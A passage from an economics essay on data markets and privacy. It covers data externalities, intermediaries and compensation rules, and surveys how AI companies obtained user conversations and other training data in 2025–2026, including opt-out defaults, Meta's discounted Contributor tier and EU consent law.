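Suppose half of the variation in willingness to pay is common to all consumers and half is individual, and that each consumer already knows her own tastes. The intermediary removes names from the data, so the producer must charge everyone the same price. We scale the dollar amounts so that the data are worth about $1 per consumer to the producer. With 100 consumers, the producer pays $101 and the consumers receive $3 in total, or 3 cents each. With 10,000 consumers, the producer pays $10,001 and the consumers still receive $3 in total. In both cases each consumer loses about $1.50, because the producer charges more when consumers want its product most.

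Bergemann and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the errors in people's data are independent. Total payments to consumers stay below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers.

One objection is that this works only if everybody expects everybody else to sell. If Ann and Ben each expected the other to refuse, neither would accept $1.90. The platform could still pay Ann $10 and then Ben $1.90, but that would cost more than their data are worth to it. With many consumers, such a plan becomes cheap, because the intermediary can approach them one at a time and pay each as if she were the last to join. In the example, the first consumer gets $3, the second $1.50 and the third $1. Buying from all 10,000 costs about $29, compared with the $10,001 the intermediary gets from the producer.

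Anonymity helps keep the payments this low. If the producer could see names and charge personalised prices, each consumer's data would always affect her own price, and her payment could not fall to zero however many people joined. Removing names protects consumers from personalised prices, but it also lets the intermediary get their data for almost nothing.

Data externalities can also be positive. Bergemann and colleagues describe patients who try a new therapy while a common health shock affects all of them. A patient cannot tell from her own experience how much is due to the therapy, but the others' data let her separate its effect from the shock's. Sharing can make these patients better off, yet an intermediary cannot profit from it. To profit, it needs other people's data alone to explain at least a third as much about each consumer as everyone's data together, and here they explain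 nothing about the therapy's value to her. A data market can therefore collect too little data as well as too much. Buyers also affect one another. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) points out that a dataset can be worth less to a company once its competitors have it, and more to organisations that work together.

### Taxes, intermediaries and collective bargaining

A tax could stop harmful sales. In the example of Ann and Ben, the platform earns only 20 cents, so a tax of 11 cents on each sale would end the trade and leave everyone $16 better off in total. In other cases, the same tax might prevent sales that benefit both sides. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a separate tax rate for each person would give the best possible result, but the tax authority would need to know how much each person values privacy and how closely everyone's data are related. They call this impractical.

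They propose instead that people send their data to a trusted intermediary, which removes anything that would reveal information about people who don't want to share. If Ann wants to sell and Ben doesn't, the intermediary subtracts 0.9 times Ben's number from Ann's and gives the platform only the result. The result is uncorrelated with Ben's number, so the platform learns nothing about him. To buy his data as well, it would have to pay him the full $10.

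Here, this protection must also reduce what the platform learns about people who do share, although Acemoglu and colleagues state that it does not. The transformed number explains only 19 per cent of the variation in Ann's number, because the other 81 per cent is also information about Ben. If Ann and Ben are very similar, the platform cannot learn much about one while learning nothing about the other.

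Ben also has to give his data to the intermediary to keep them from the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only if everyone can trust the intermediary completely. A simpler rule would let people decide whether a company may target them with advertisements or services based on other people's data. Ben could then forbid the platform to act on what it infers about him from Ann's data, though he would have to trust it to comply.

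Collective bargaining deals with the problem more directly, because people who refuse together can protect privacy that none of them could protect alone. Suppose three people each have $10 worth of privacy to lose, and each person's data have a correlation of 0.9 with the others'. If all three sell separately, each should accept $1.47. As a union, they can demand $10 each. But if the third person doesn't mind sharing and sells independently, the other two can protect only $1.90 each, even if they stay united.

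A data labour union would have a serious weakness. If two thirds of a group of similar people withhold their data, the platform can still learn most of what it wants from the rest, whereas a strike by two thirds of a factory's workers badly hurts production. A union may be stronger when its members' data come from skilled work that outsiders cannot copy, which is the kind of data Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues care about most. Besides money, a union could negotiate a common level of privacy for its members, which works much better than individual choice in the model of Bassily and colleagues.

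### Dividing the total value

A union that won a share of the total would need a rule for dividing that share among its members. The best-known rule is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Under this rule, each person receives the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining.

In the example, the platform gains $2 from complete information about one person. Ann's data alone are worth $3.62 to it, $2 for what they reveal about her and $1.62 for what they reveal about Ben. Both people's data together are worth $4. Ann therefore adds $3.62 if she comes first and $0.38 if she comes second, and her Shapley value is the average, $2. Her *marginal contribution*, which is what the platform would lose if she alone left, is $0.38. Shapley values always add up to the total, so a million identical contributors to the billion-dollar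 model would receive $998 each instead of $1.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every possible combination of contributors. With 20 people there are more than a million combinations, so a company with many contributors has to rely on estimates. The rule also ignores what people lose by sharing. Ann's $2 is slightly more than the $1.90 she should accept, but she still loses $10 worth of privacy.

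Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, examine how such rules work when people can come and go. A platform has a budget B, and each contributor has a private cost of taking part. The platform sees who has joined and how much the group's contributions are worth, but it doesn't ask about costs. Contributions can overlap, so each new one adds less as the group grows. The paper compares two payment rules, where v(S) is the value of group S:

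- Under the Shapley rule, each contributor receives B times her share of the group's total Shapley value.
- Under the marginal-contribution rule, she receives B·(v(S) − v(S without her))/v(S).

Under the Shapley rule, the group may have no stable membership, even when everyone's cost is tiny compared with the budget. Whoever is in the group, somebody would gain by joining or leaving. This surprised Anagnostides and colleagues, because the Shapley value guarantees stability in many related problems.

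The marginal-contribution rule always allows a stable group if everyone's cost is below the budget B. Suppose someone with cost c considers joining group S, which would raise its value from v(S) to v(S′). She gains by joining if B·(v(S′) − v(S))/v(S′) > c, which rearranges to v(S′)·(1 − c/B) > v(S). Let a group's score be its value multiplied by (1 − c/B) for each member. Joining or leaving then benefits the person who does it exactly when it raises the score. There are only finitely many possible groups, so the score cannot keep rising and the moves must eventually stop.

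People may settle into a group that is far from ideal. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a cost of $1, and the budget is $4. Whoever joins first receives $4. If the second person joined, each would receive only $0.38, which is less than their cost, so the second person stays out. The platform still gets 90 per cent of the possible value from one person because Ann's and Ben's data overlap so much. Under the Shapley rule, each would receive $2 and both would join.

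In general, if nobody's cost is more than a fraction λ of the budget, any stable group is worth at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) times as much as the best group the platform could afford if it knew everyone's cost. For λ = 0.1, this guarantee is about 47 per cent, and it approaches half as λ gets smaller. No rule that ignores costs and uses no randomness can guarantee more than half. Both rules still achieve about half on average when people keep adjusting their choices and never settle.

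These guarantees assume that extra data never make the result worse. Without this assumption, a broad class of natural rules offers no guarantee. The model also assumes that each person's cost of taking part is fixed, which suits a musician or a video maker who spends time on each contribution. It fits privacy less well, because Ann's loss from sharing falls from $10 to $1.90 once Ben has shared.

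### Ten dollars with privacy or twelve without

Estimates of what people think their privacy is worth vary widely. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) list studies in which the value Americans place on avoiding telemarketing calls ranges from a few cents to slightly more than $30. In a 2002 survey, 82 per cent of online shoppers said they would give a new shopping site their personal data for a chance to win $100. Most of this research measured what people would accept to reveal information rather than what they would pay to protect it.

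Acquisti and colleagues tested whether the two questions have the same answer. Over three weekend days, they recruited 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh to fill in a short survey in return for a gift card. The researchers would link purchases made with a $12 card to the shopper's name, but not purchases made with a $10 card. All the shoppers in the main experiment chose between these two cards, but the researchers randomly varied how they presented the choice.

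| How shoppers received the offer | Share who chose the $10 anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Given the anonymous card, then allowed to swap | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Given the identified card, then allowed to swap | 9.7% |

More than half of the shoppers who started with privacy refused to sell it for $2, but fewer than one in ten of those who started without it would pay $2 to get it. The order in which the researchers described the cards also seemed to matter, although that difference was only marginally significant. Shoppers understood the offer, since 95.7 per cent of a further group chose a $12 anonymous card over a $10 identified one.

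The most likely explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Suppose a shopper values anonymity at $3 and losses count double for her. If she has the anonymous card, giving it up feels like losing $6 to gain $2, so she keeps it. If she has the identified card, giving up $2 for anonymity feels like losing $4 to gain $3, so she keeps that card. Neither a difference in wealth nor a data externality can explain the result, because shoppers in every group chose between the same two outcomes and knew equally little about what other shoppers would do.

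A company can therefore get very different results from the same price. About 48 per cent of people like these shoppers would share their data if the company kept it private by default and offered $2 for it, but about 90 per cent would if the company collected it by default and charged $2 for privacy. Neither percentage is clearly the true measure of people's willingness to share. Acquisti and colleagues also warn of a vicious circle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and so give more of it away.

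The experiment measured a mild loss of privacy. The shoppers had already given the researchers their names, and anyone with the identified card could avoid using it for purchases she wanted to hide. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to medical records, and because the sample was narrow, it may not carry over to men either.

### A pizza for friends' email addresses

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied real choices made by students. In 2014, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encouraged undergraduates to experiment with Bitcoin, and 3,108 of them had to choose an online wallet to hold it, according to Stanford News (2017). The researchers asked students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The pizza made students more willing to give away the addresses, whatever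 they had said about privacy in a survey.

In their later account, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) reported that students also gave up privacy to avoid small inconveniences or after reading comforting but irrelevant information. The Stanford article concluded that telling people how a company will use their data and letting them choose, the usual American safeguard, is not enough.

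Students' willingness to give out email addresses for pizza is weak evidence of how much they value their own privacy, because the addresses belonged to their friends. This is a data externality: the student got the pizza, while her friends bore the risk of unwanted email. A price that satisfies the student may not compensate her friends. The wallet choices are better evidence, since they affected the students' own data.

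### Why people mind

People may want privacy for its own sake, or because disclosure would harm them, for example through a higher price or a refused loan. Economists call the first preference intrinsic and the second instrumental. Tesary Lin separated the two in a laboratory experiment and, according to Bergemann and colleagues, also found data externalities.

The distinction affects both what a collector should pay and whose data it gets. An instrumental loss depends on what the collector does with the data, so a binding promise not to raise prices could lower the payment people need, but it wouldn't help someone who simply dislikes being known. Instrumental concerns are also more likely to bias a sample, because a person with an illness has more to lose from an insurer than a healthy person does, while a general dislike of being watched need not be related to health.

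People also seem to care about who profits from their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* finds that people are less willing to share when the possibility that the collector will sell their data to others is prominent. Neither fear that more organisations would see the data nor any difference in risk between the first recipient and later ones explained this reluctance. Perhaps people object to others earning money from their data, in which case a share of the proceeds might persuade them better than a stronger security guarantee.

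That possibility matters for AI companies that train models on users' conversations, but none of these experiments measured the price of a chatbot conversation. The price of a purchase record is a poor guide, because conversations can contain health worries, work documents and details about other people, and users cannot easily tell what a model will learn from them. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closer because it involved an AI assistant, but it measured reactions to the risk of a leak, not to training.

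### Do small payments show that people don't care?

Some economists have concluded from behavior that people don't value privacy much. The argument has some force, because people risk little by saying in a survey that they care about privacy, while the students and shoppers faced real consequences. If most people don't mind sharing their data, a free service would be ample compensation, and high payments would waste the collector's money.

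The gift card results count against a simple version of this view. If the choices of the 9.7 per cent who paid for anonymity show what people really want, then the 52.1 per cent who refused to sell it must have made a mistake, and we cannot tell from the data which group was mistaken. The results also weaken the case for taking high asking prices at face value.

People may also accept low prices for their data because they rarely know what will happen to it. But poor information doesn't fully explain their inconsistent choices. The shoppers chose differently even though they received the same information about the cards, and the MIT students responded to irrelevant information. However, Bassily and colleagues cite studies in which people could understand their own preferences about differential privacy and weigh them against the benefits of sharing.

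Acemoglu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume people make mistakes. Ann knows exactly what her privacy is worth and still accepts $1.90, because Ben has already revealed the rest of her information. An economist who saw only her decision would estimate the value of her privacy at a fifth of the true figure. To find the true figure, the economist would have to ask what she would accept if Ben's data stayed private too. Evidence on valuations was limited even before anyone tried to allow for this, as Prince and Wallsten (2020) observed in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, which set out to compare countries and types of service.

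## How AI companies obtain user data in 2025 and 2026

A chatbot user may share her conversations with an AI company without ever having decided to, while a lawyer may earn $400 an hour for teaching and grading a model. The table sorts the main ways AI companies obtain data by what people get in return and what they would lose by refusing. The last column matters most, because a reward that people keep after refusing can't be their reason for sharing.

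| Arrangement | Example | What the provider gets | What she loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing by default | Consumer plans of ChatGPT and Claude | The chatbot | Nothing |
| Discount for sharing | Meta's Contributor tier, OpenAI's free tokens | Cheaper use of a model | The discount |
| Cash for existing records | Verb, Vana, Kled | Money, often very little | The money |
| Data made to order | Experts hired through Mercor | An hourly wage | The wage |
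| Licence from a platform | Google's deal with Reddit | Use of the platform, which keeps the fee | The platform, if she stops posting there |

### Sharing by default

OpenAI trains on the conversations of people with ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless they switch off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, switching it off keeps new conversations out of training, and users can keep their chat history. They also keep access to the same model. Business and university customers, and developers who use OpenAI's models through an API (an interface for other software), have to opt in before OpenAI trains on their data.

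Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations with its chatbot Claude only if they opted in. Since 25 September 2025 it may do so unless they opt out, a change that Wheeler (2025) describes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". The new terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the coding agent Claude Code when used from those accounts, but not business, government, education or API customers. Even if users opt out, Anthropic can still train on conversations that they have rated or that it has flagged for safety reasons, according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*.

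Users had a choice both before and after this change, which altered only what happens to people who do nothing. The starting point had a large effect in the gift card experiment. The effect may be smaller for chatbots because changing a setting is free, but users first have to know the setting exists.

People who opt out of sharing their data keep their personal benefits and still benefit from everyone else's data, so in theory every informed user who minds sharing even slightly would opt out. If most people leave sharing on, they may not mind, may want to help, may not know about the setting, or may not have got round to changing it. Opt-out rates alone could not distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published any. A company could learn more by changing the default for a random sample of new users.

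Sharing data by default tests neither payment nor service in return as a way to get people to share. It does suggest that companies doubt most users would agree if asked, since otherwise they would lose little by asking. Companies also treat customers with more bargaining power differently. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that large firms buy more expensive corporate plans to protect their data, according to InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report.

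The same summary includes a claim by Mario Zechner, who develops the open-source coding tool Pi, that coding agents improved sharply between April and October 2025 because Anthropic stored Claude Code sessions by default and used them for training. The dates fit poorly with Wheeler's account, because Anthropic's opt-out terms took effect only in the last weeks of that period.

### The people who read the conversations

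In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Internal documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI told Cox that it first uses a model to remove personal information from conversations, and it acknowledges that the model makes mistakes. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

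Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their conversations. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. In its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, OpenAI tells users that authorised staff may access their content to improve its models unless they have opted out, and asks them not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Constantin adds that Anthropic also uses human reviewers, after removing account identifiers, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

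These reports weaken the argument that users have accepted a fair trade. Users who think that only software handles their words underestimate the privacy they give up for the service. Better disclosure might also change the data. Conversations are useful to OpenAI partly because people describe their real problems to get help, and they might leave out embarrassing details if they pictured a stranger reading.

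### A discount for sharing

Meta makes the exchange explicit in its prices. On 5 August 2026 it released a coding agent, Muse Code, with two sets of prices, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). It kept those prices for the Muse Spark 1.3 model in September. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. "Cached" input is text the model has already processed in an earlier request.

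| | Standard tier | Contributor tier |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Requests allowed per minute | 3,000 | 100 |
| Meta may train on the customer's data | No | Yes |

The prices come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. The request limits come from LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, which also states that the discount has no end date. LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* still listed the Contributor tier in November. Both tiers run the same model, and Meta's *Models* describes the lower price as an exchange for permission to train on customers' prompts and the model's replies.

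The two tiers work like the fees and refunds in Fallah and colleagues' model, except that customers choose a tier themselves, so Meta does not need to ask what privacy is worth to each of them. The discount is also the best test of paying people for data among the current arrangements, because a customer who refuses to share data pays more, and the only other difference is the request limit.

It is less clear what the discount measures. The investor Tunguz assumes 30 input tokens for every output token and finds that the standard tier costs about $1.35 per million tokens and the Contributor tier about $0.10. He takes the difference of $1.24 as the value Meta places on the data. But coding agents resend much of the same text, so a large part of their input is cached. If 90% of the input were cached, the difference would fall to about $0.37.

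On Tunguz's assumptions, a developer who uses 10 million tokens a month saves about $12 by sharing her data, or a little under $4 when cached input is counted. If she accepts the discount, she values her privacy at no more than that, and if she declines, she values it at that much or more, unless she has another reason to stay on the standard tier. Meta's reasons for offering the discount are harder to infer. It may value the data, or it may want to undercut its rivals for price-sensitive customers while charging more to companies that cannot share.

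The writer M.G. Siegler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic get similar data for free, though users can restrict it. Meta entered the market for coding agents late, and in Fallah and colleagues' model a new service also has to offer its first users more. Meta's offer is consistent with that model, but it could also be an ordinary introductory price.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders chose the Contributor tier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). This is the only public figure on uptake. It means at least one in ten, and probably less than a majority, since Wang would have had good reason to mention a majority. Many coders therefore seem to turn down a discount of more than 90 per cent. Some presumably care about privacy, but others need more than 100 requests a minute or have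 promised a client not to share its code. Meta could find out how much the price matters by offering different discounts to randomly chosen customers.

The people who accept probably write different code from those who don't. Vercel, which resells access to the model, advises developers to keep clients' code, personal data, secrets and unreleased products off the Contributor tier. If they follow this advice, Meta learns mostly from public and hobby projects. Developers who ignore it are selling other people's information, as the MIT students did with their friends' email addresses. Vercel warns that this can happen by accident, because a coding agent may read neighbouring folders and send Meta more than the developer intended.

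A discount is harder to exploit with invented data than a flat fee, because a Contributor customer who sends meaningless requests still pays for them. The discount is useful only to people with real work to do, so the data are more likely to be genuine.

OpenAI has offered developers a smaller version of this deal since December 2024, according to its *Good News! Extended*. Eligible organisations that share their API traffic get up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones. Accounts in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. Sharing is off by default, and only an organisation's owner can turn it on. OpenAI says in *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* that it will give 30 days' notice before ending the programme.

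Because the free tokens are capped, a company that sends 100 million tokens a day to the larger models through a shared project gets at most 1 per cent of them free, while OpenAI can learn from them all. The company would do better to share one small project, use the free tokens there and keep everything else private, which the settings allow. OpenAI then gets a sample from many customers instead of everything from a few. That suits OpenAI if each additional record from the same source is worth less than the last, although it may simply want to limit the cost.

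Neither company offers better accuracy in return for data, and customers on Meta's standard tier get the same model as those who contribute data. A company that competes for customers has a good reason not to give a weaker product to the ones who pay most.

### Cash for personal data

Several companies pay individuals directly for their data. Verb launched a marketplace for this in August 2026, described in Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*. Users install a tracker on their phones, choose which activity it may record, such as shopping or social media use, and set a price with the help of an estimate from Verb. Any company they haven't blocked can then buy the data. Verb leaves out passwords, text messages and health data, and expects AI companies to be its largest customers.

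Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers for their data have struggled to catch on, and low payouts may be why. Vana, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks people to pool their data and decide together who may train on them. More than a million people have contributed, but a typical payout is only a few dollars, according to the business site Quartz. Its chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, has said, "My data on its own isn't that valuable". Each additional record is worth less to a buyer, so one person's data earns little. Few people will install a tracker and read a contract for $3, and a buyer who finds them too expensive can look for similar people or for a platform that collects the same data by default.

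Unlike FairQuery, Verb's pricing rule gives a seller a reason to overstate her cost, because she receives the price she names. Pooling data should help people bargain, but Vana's contributors would gain real power only if buyers had no good substitutes for their pool.

Other apps, including Kled AI and Silencio, pay people to upload videos, audio and personal interactions. Digital Watch's *Human data demand fuels new global digital economy* reports that the pay is most attractive where jobs are scarce or the currency is unstable, though people in richer countries also sell data to cover rising living costs. Laudon's prediction that low prices would tempt few poor people looks doubtful when a company pays in a strong currency and recruits worldwide. The data may then come disproportionately from people who need the money.

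Contributors may grant very broad rights over their recordings, sometimes irreversibly, and the risks include fake media and copies of a person's identity. An irreversible licence is difficult to price in the models because each use of the data adds to the privacy loss. If each use causes a privacy loss worth 1 cent, a payment of $3 covers 300 uses, but the licence doesn't limit the number of uses. A seller therefore cannot know whether the payment will cover her privacy loss, as her participation constraint requires.

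### Experts, and platforms that sell for their users

People who create data to order get the highest pay. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Companies such as Mercor find the experts and place them with AI developers. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30 per cent of participants.

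Tunguz estimates that a checked piece of expert reasoning costs $5 to $50, while Meta's discount works out to about a third of a cent for an ordinary exchange of 3,000 tokens. The prices aren't directly comparable, because the developer's exchange hasn't been checked and may contain errors. The gap still supports part of Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues' argument, that good data need skilled work and companies would have to pay for it. It doesn't settle the dispute over paying ordinary users. Both sides would expect the experts to be paid, since hardly anyone would mark legal answers all day for a slightly better chatbot. The experts also receive a wage, not a share of the model's later earnings.

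AI companies now also want to buy files and emails that employees have already written. *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, quotes a November 2026 WIRED article about this trade. A union has objected, and EPIC has filed a court brief on behalf of flight attendants. EPIC's general counsel doubts that removing names can fully solve the privacy problem. The firm that owns the files, rather than the employees who wrote them, would normally receive the fee.

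Licences for online content work in a similar way. Quartz lists the main reported deals:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million |

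Reddit is the most revealing case because its users write the posts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that the company should not give its data to some of the world's largest firms for free. Users had given Reddit those posts in return for a place to publish and read them. If 60 million people had written the posts, Google's payment of $60 million a year would come to only $1 each.

Reddit has bargaining power in its deal with Google because it can threaten to withhold all of its users' posts, whereas Google would hardly notice if one person withdrew hers. In 2025 Reddit was discussing a new arrangement under which its fee would rise as its data became more useful for AI answers. It bargains much as a data union would, but it keeps the money rather than paying its users. These fees are a poor measure of what the data are worth, because part of what publishers receive may be payment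 to avoid a lawsuit.

### Consent as a condition of service in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given. To judge whether it was, regulators have to consider whether a company requires people to accept data use that the service does not need in order to use the service. Consent also requires a clear action, so leaving a default setting on does not count. A company that trains on conversations by default therefore needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh.

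Companies must also tell people who will receive their data. Constantin reports that in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice judged this duty from the point of view of the company that collects the data. OpenAI therefore cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its contractors don't know whose conversations they are reading.

The main dispute over conditional consent concerns advertising. Meta gave EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting full use of their data for personalised advertisements, which critics call "pay or consent". The European Commission rejected this arrangement in 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, and Meta planned to change the offer from January 2026. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, seemed to allow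 a reasonable fee for a version without behavioural advertising, but said that companies should also consider offering a free version with less data processing.

With Meta's Contributor tier, people who keep their data private also pay more. But the Commission's reasoning about Facebook and Instagram doesn't automatically extend to a discount on a coding tool, because a developer can easily switch to another company's model, while someone whose friends are all on Instagram can't easily leave.

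### A regulated market for personal data

Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, a February working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, propose a way out of the dispute. A large platform would have to offer the same service in three versions:

- a free version with little data processing, which would be the default;
- a subsidised version, in which users receive a benefit for letting the platform track them more widely;
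- a paid version with no data collection and no advertisements.

The default gives users bargaining power, since the private version is free and a platform has to offer people something to get them to share more data. Regulators would ban trade in sensitive data, such as health records, and test the design of choice screens to stop platforms from steering people's choices.

Heidhues and colleagues defend the sale of data, which a fundamental right protects, by comparing it to work. Europeans have a right to move freely, yet a driver who agrees to sit in a digger from eight to five gives up some of that freedom for a wage. Rather than outlaw employment, governments ban child labour, limit hours and protect unions, and the researchers want similar rules for data.

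Some of their opponents reject putting any price on personal data. The European Data Protection Board stated in its 2019 guidelines that personal data "cannot be considered as a tradeable commodity". European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, proposed in 2021 that advertisers choose ads based on a page's content instead of tracking its readers. Heidhues and colleagues reply that this would destroy much of the value of online advertising and leave users with no way to share in it. They also argue that if a platform must ask for consent but is not allowed to offer anything in return, users have no reason to agree.

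ChatGPT users can already use the free service without contributing to training, as in Bruegel's default, and they get nothing extra for sharing their data. OpenAI doesn't ask before training on their conversations, so it doesn't have to give them a reason to agree. If the law required it to ask, it would probably have to offer a reward like Meta's, and the number of people who accepted would show what a company has to offer for a conversation.

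People might not earn much from their data. Heidhues and colleagues put the combined 2024 profits of Google and Meta at €149 billion, of which perhaps €30–45 billion came from Europe. Divided among the EU's roughly 450 million people, that would be €67 to €100 each a year, even if the companies paid out all of their European profit. The researchers admit that nobody knows what prices would emerge, and that a small website would need an intermediary to make such trades worthwhile. EU law currently stops data intermediaries from profiting from the trade, although the Commission proposed loosening the rules for them in November 2025.

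Individual choice would also leave the data externality in place, because data sold by similar people would still reveal information about someone who kept the private default. The analogy with work is weakest here, since a digger driver who stops working no longer supplies her labour, whatever other drivers do.

Heidhues and colleagues suggest limiting how long companies may store data, which would do advertisers little harm because data such as a search for flights to Lisbon is soon out of date. The limit suits AI training less well, because a company can delete a conversation after a month and still keep the model trained on it.
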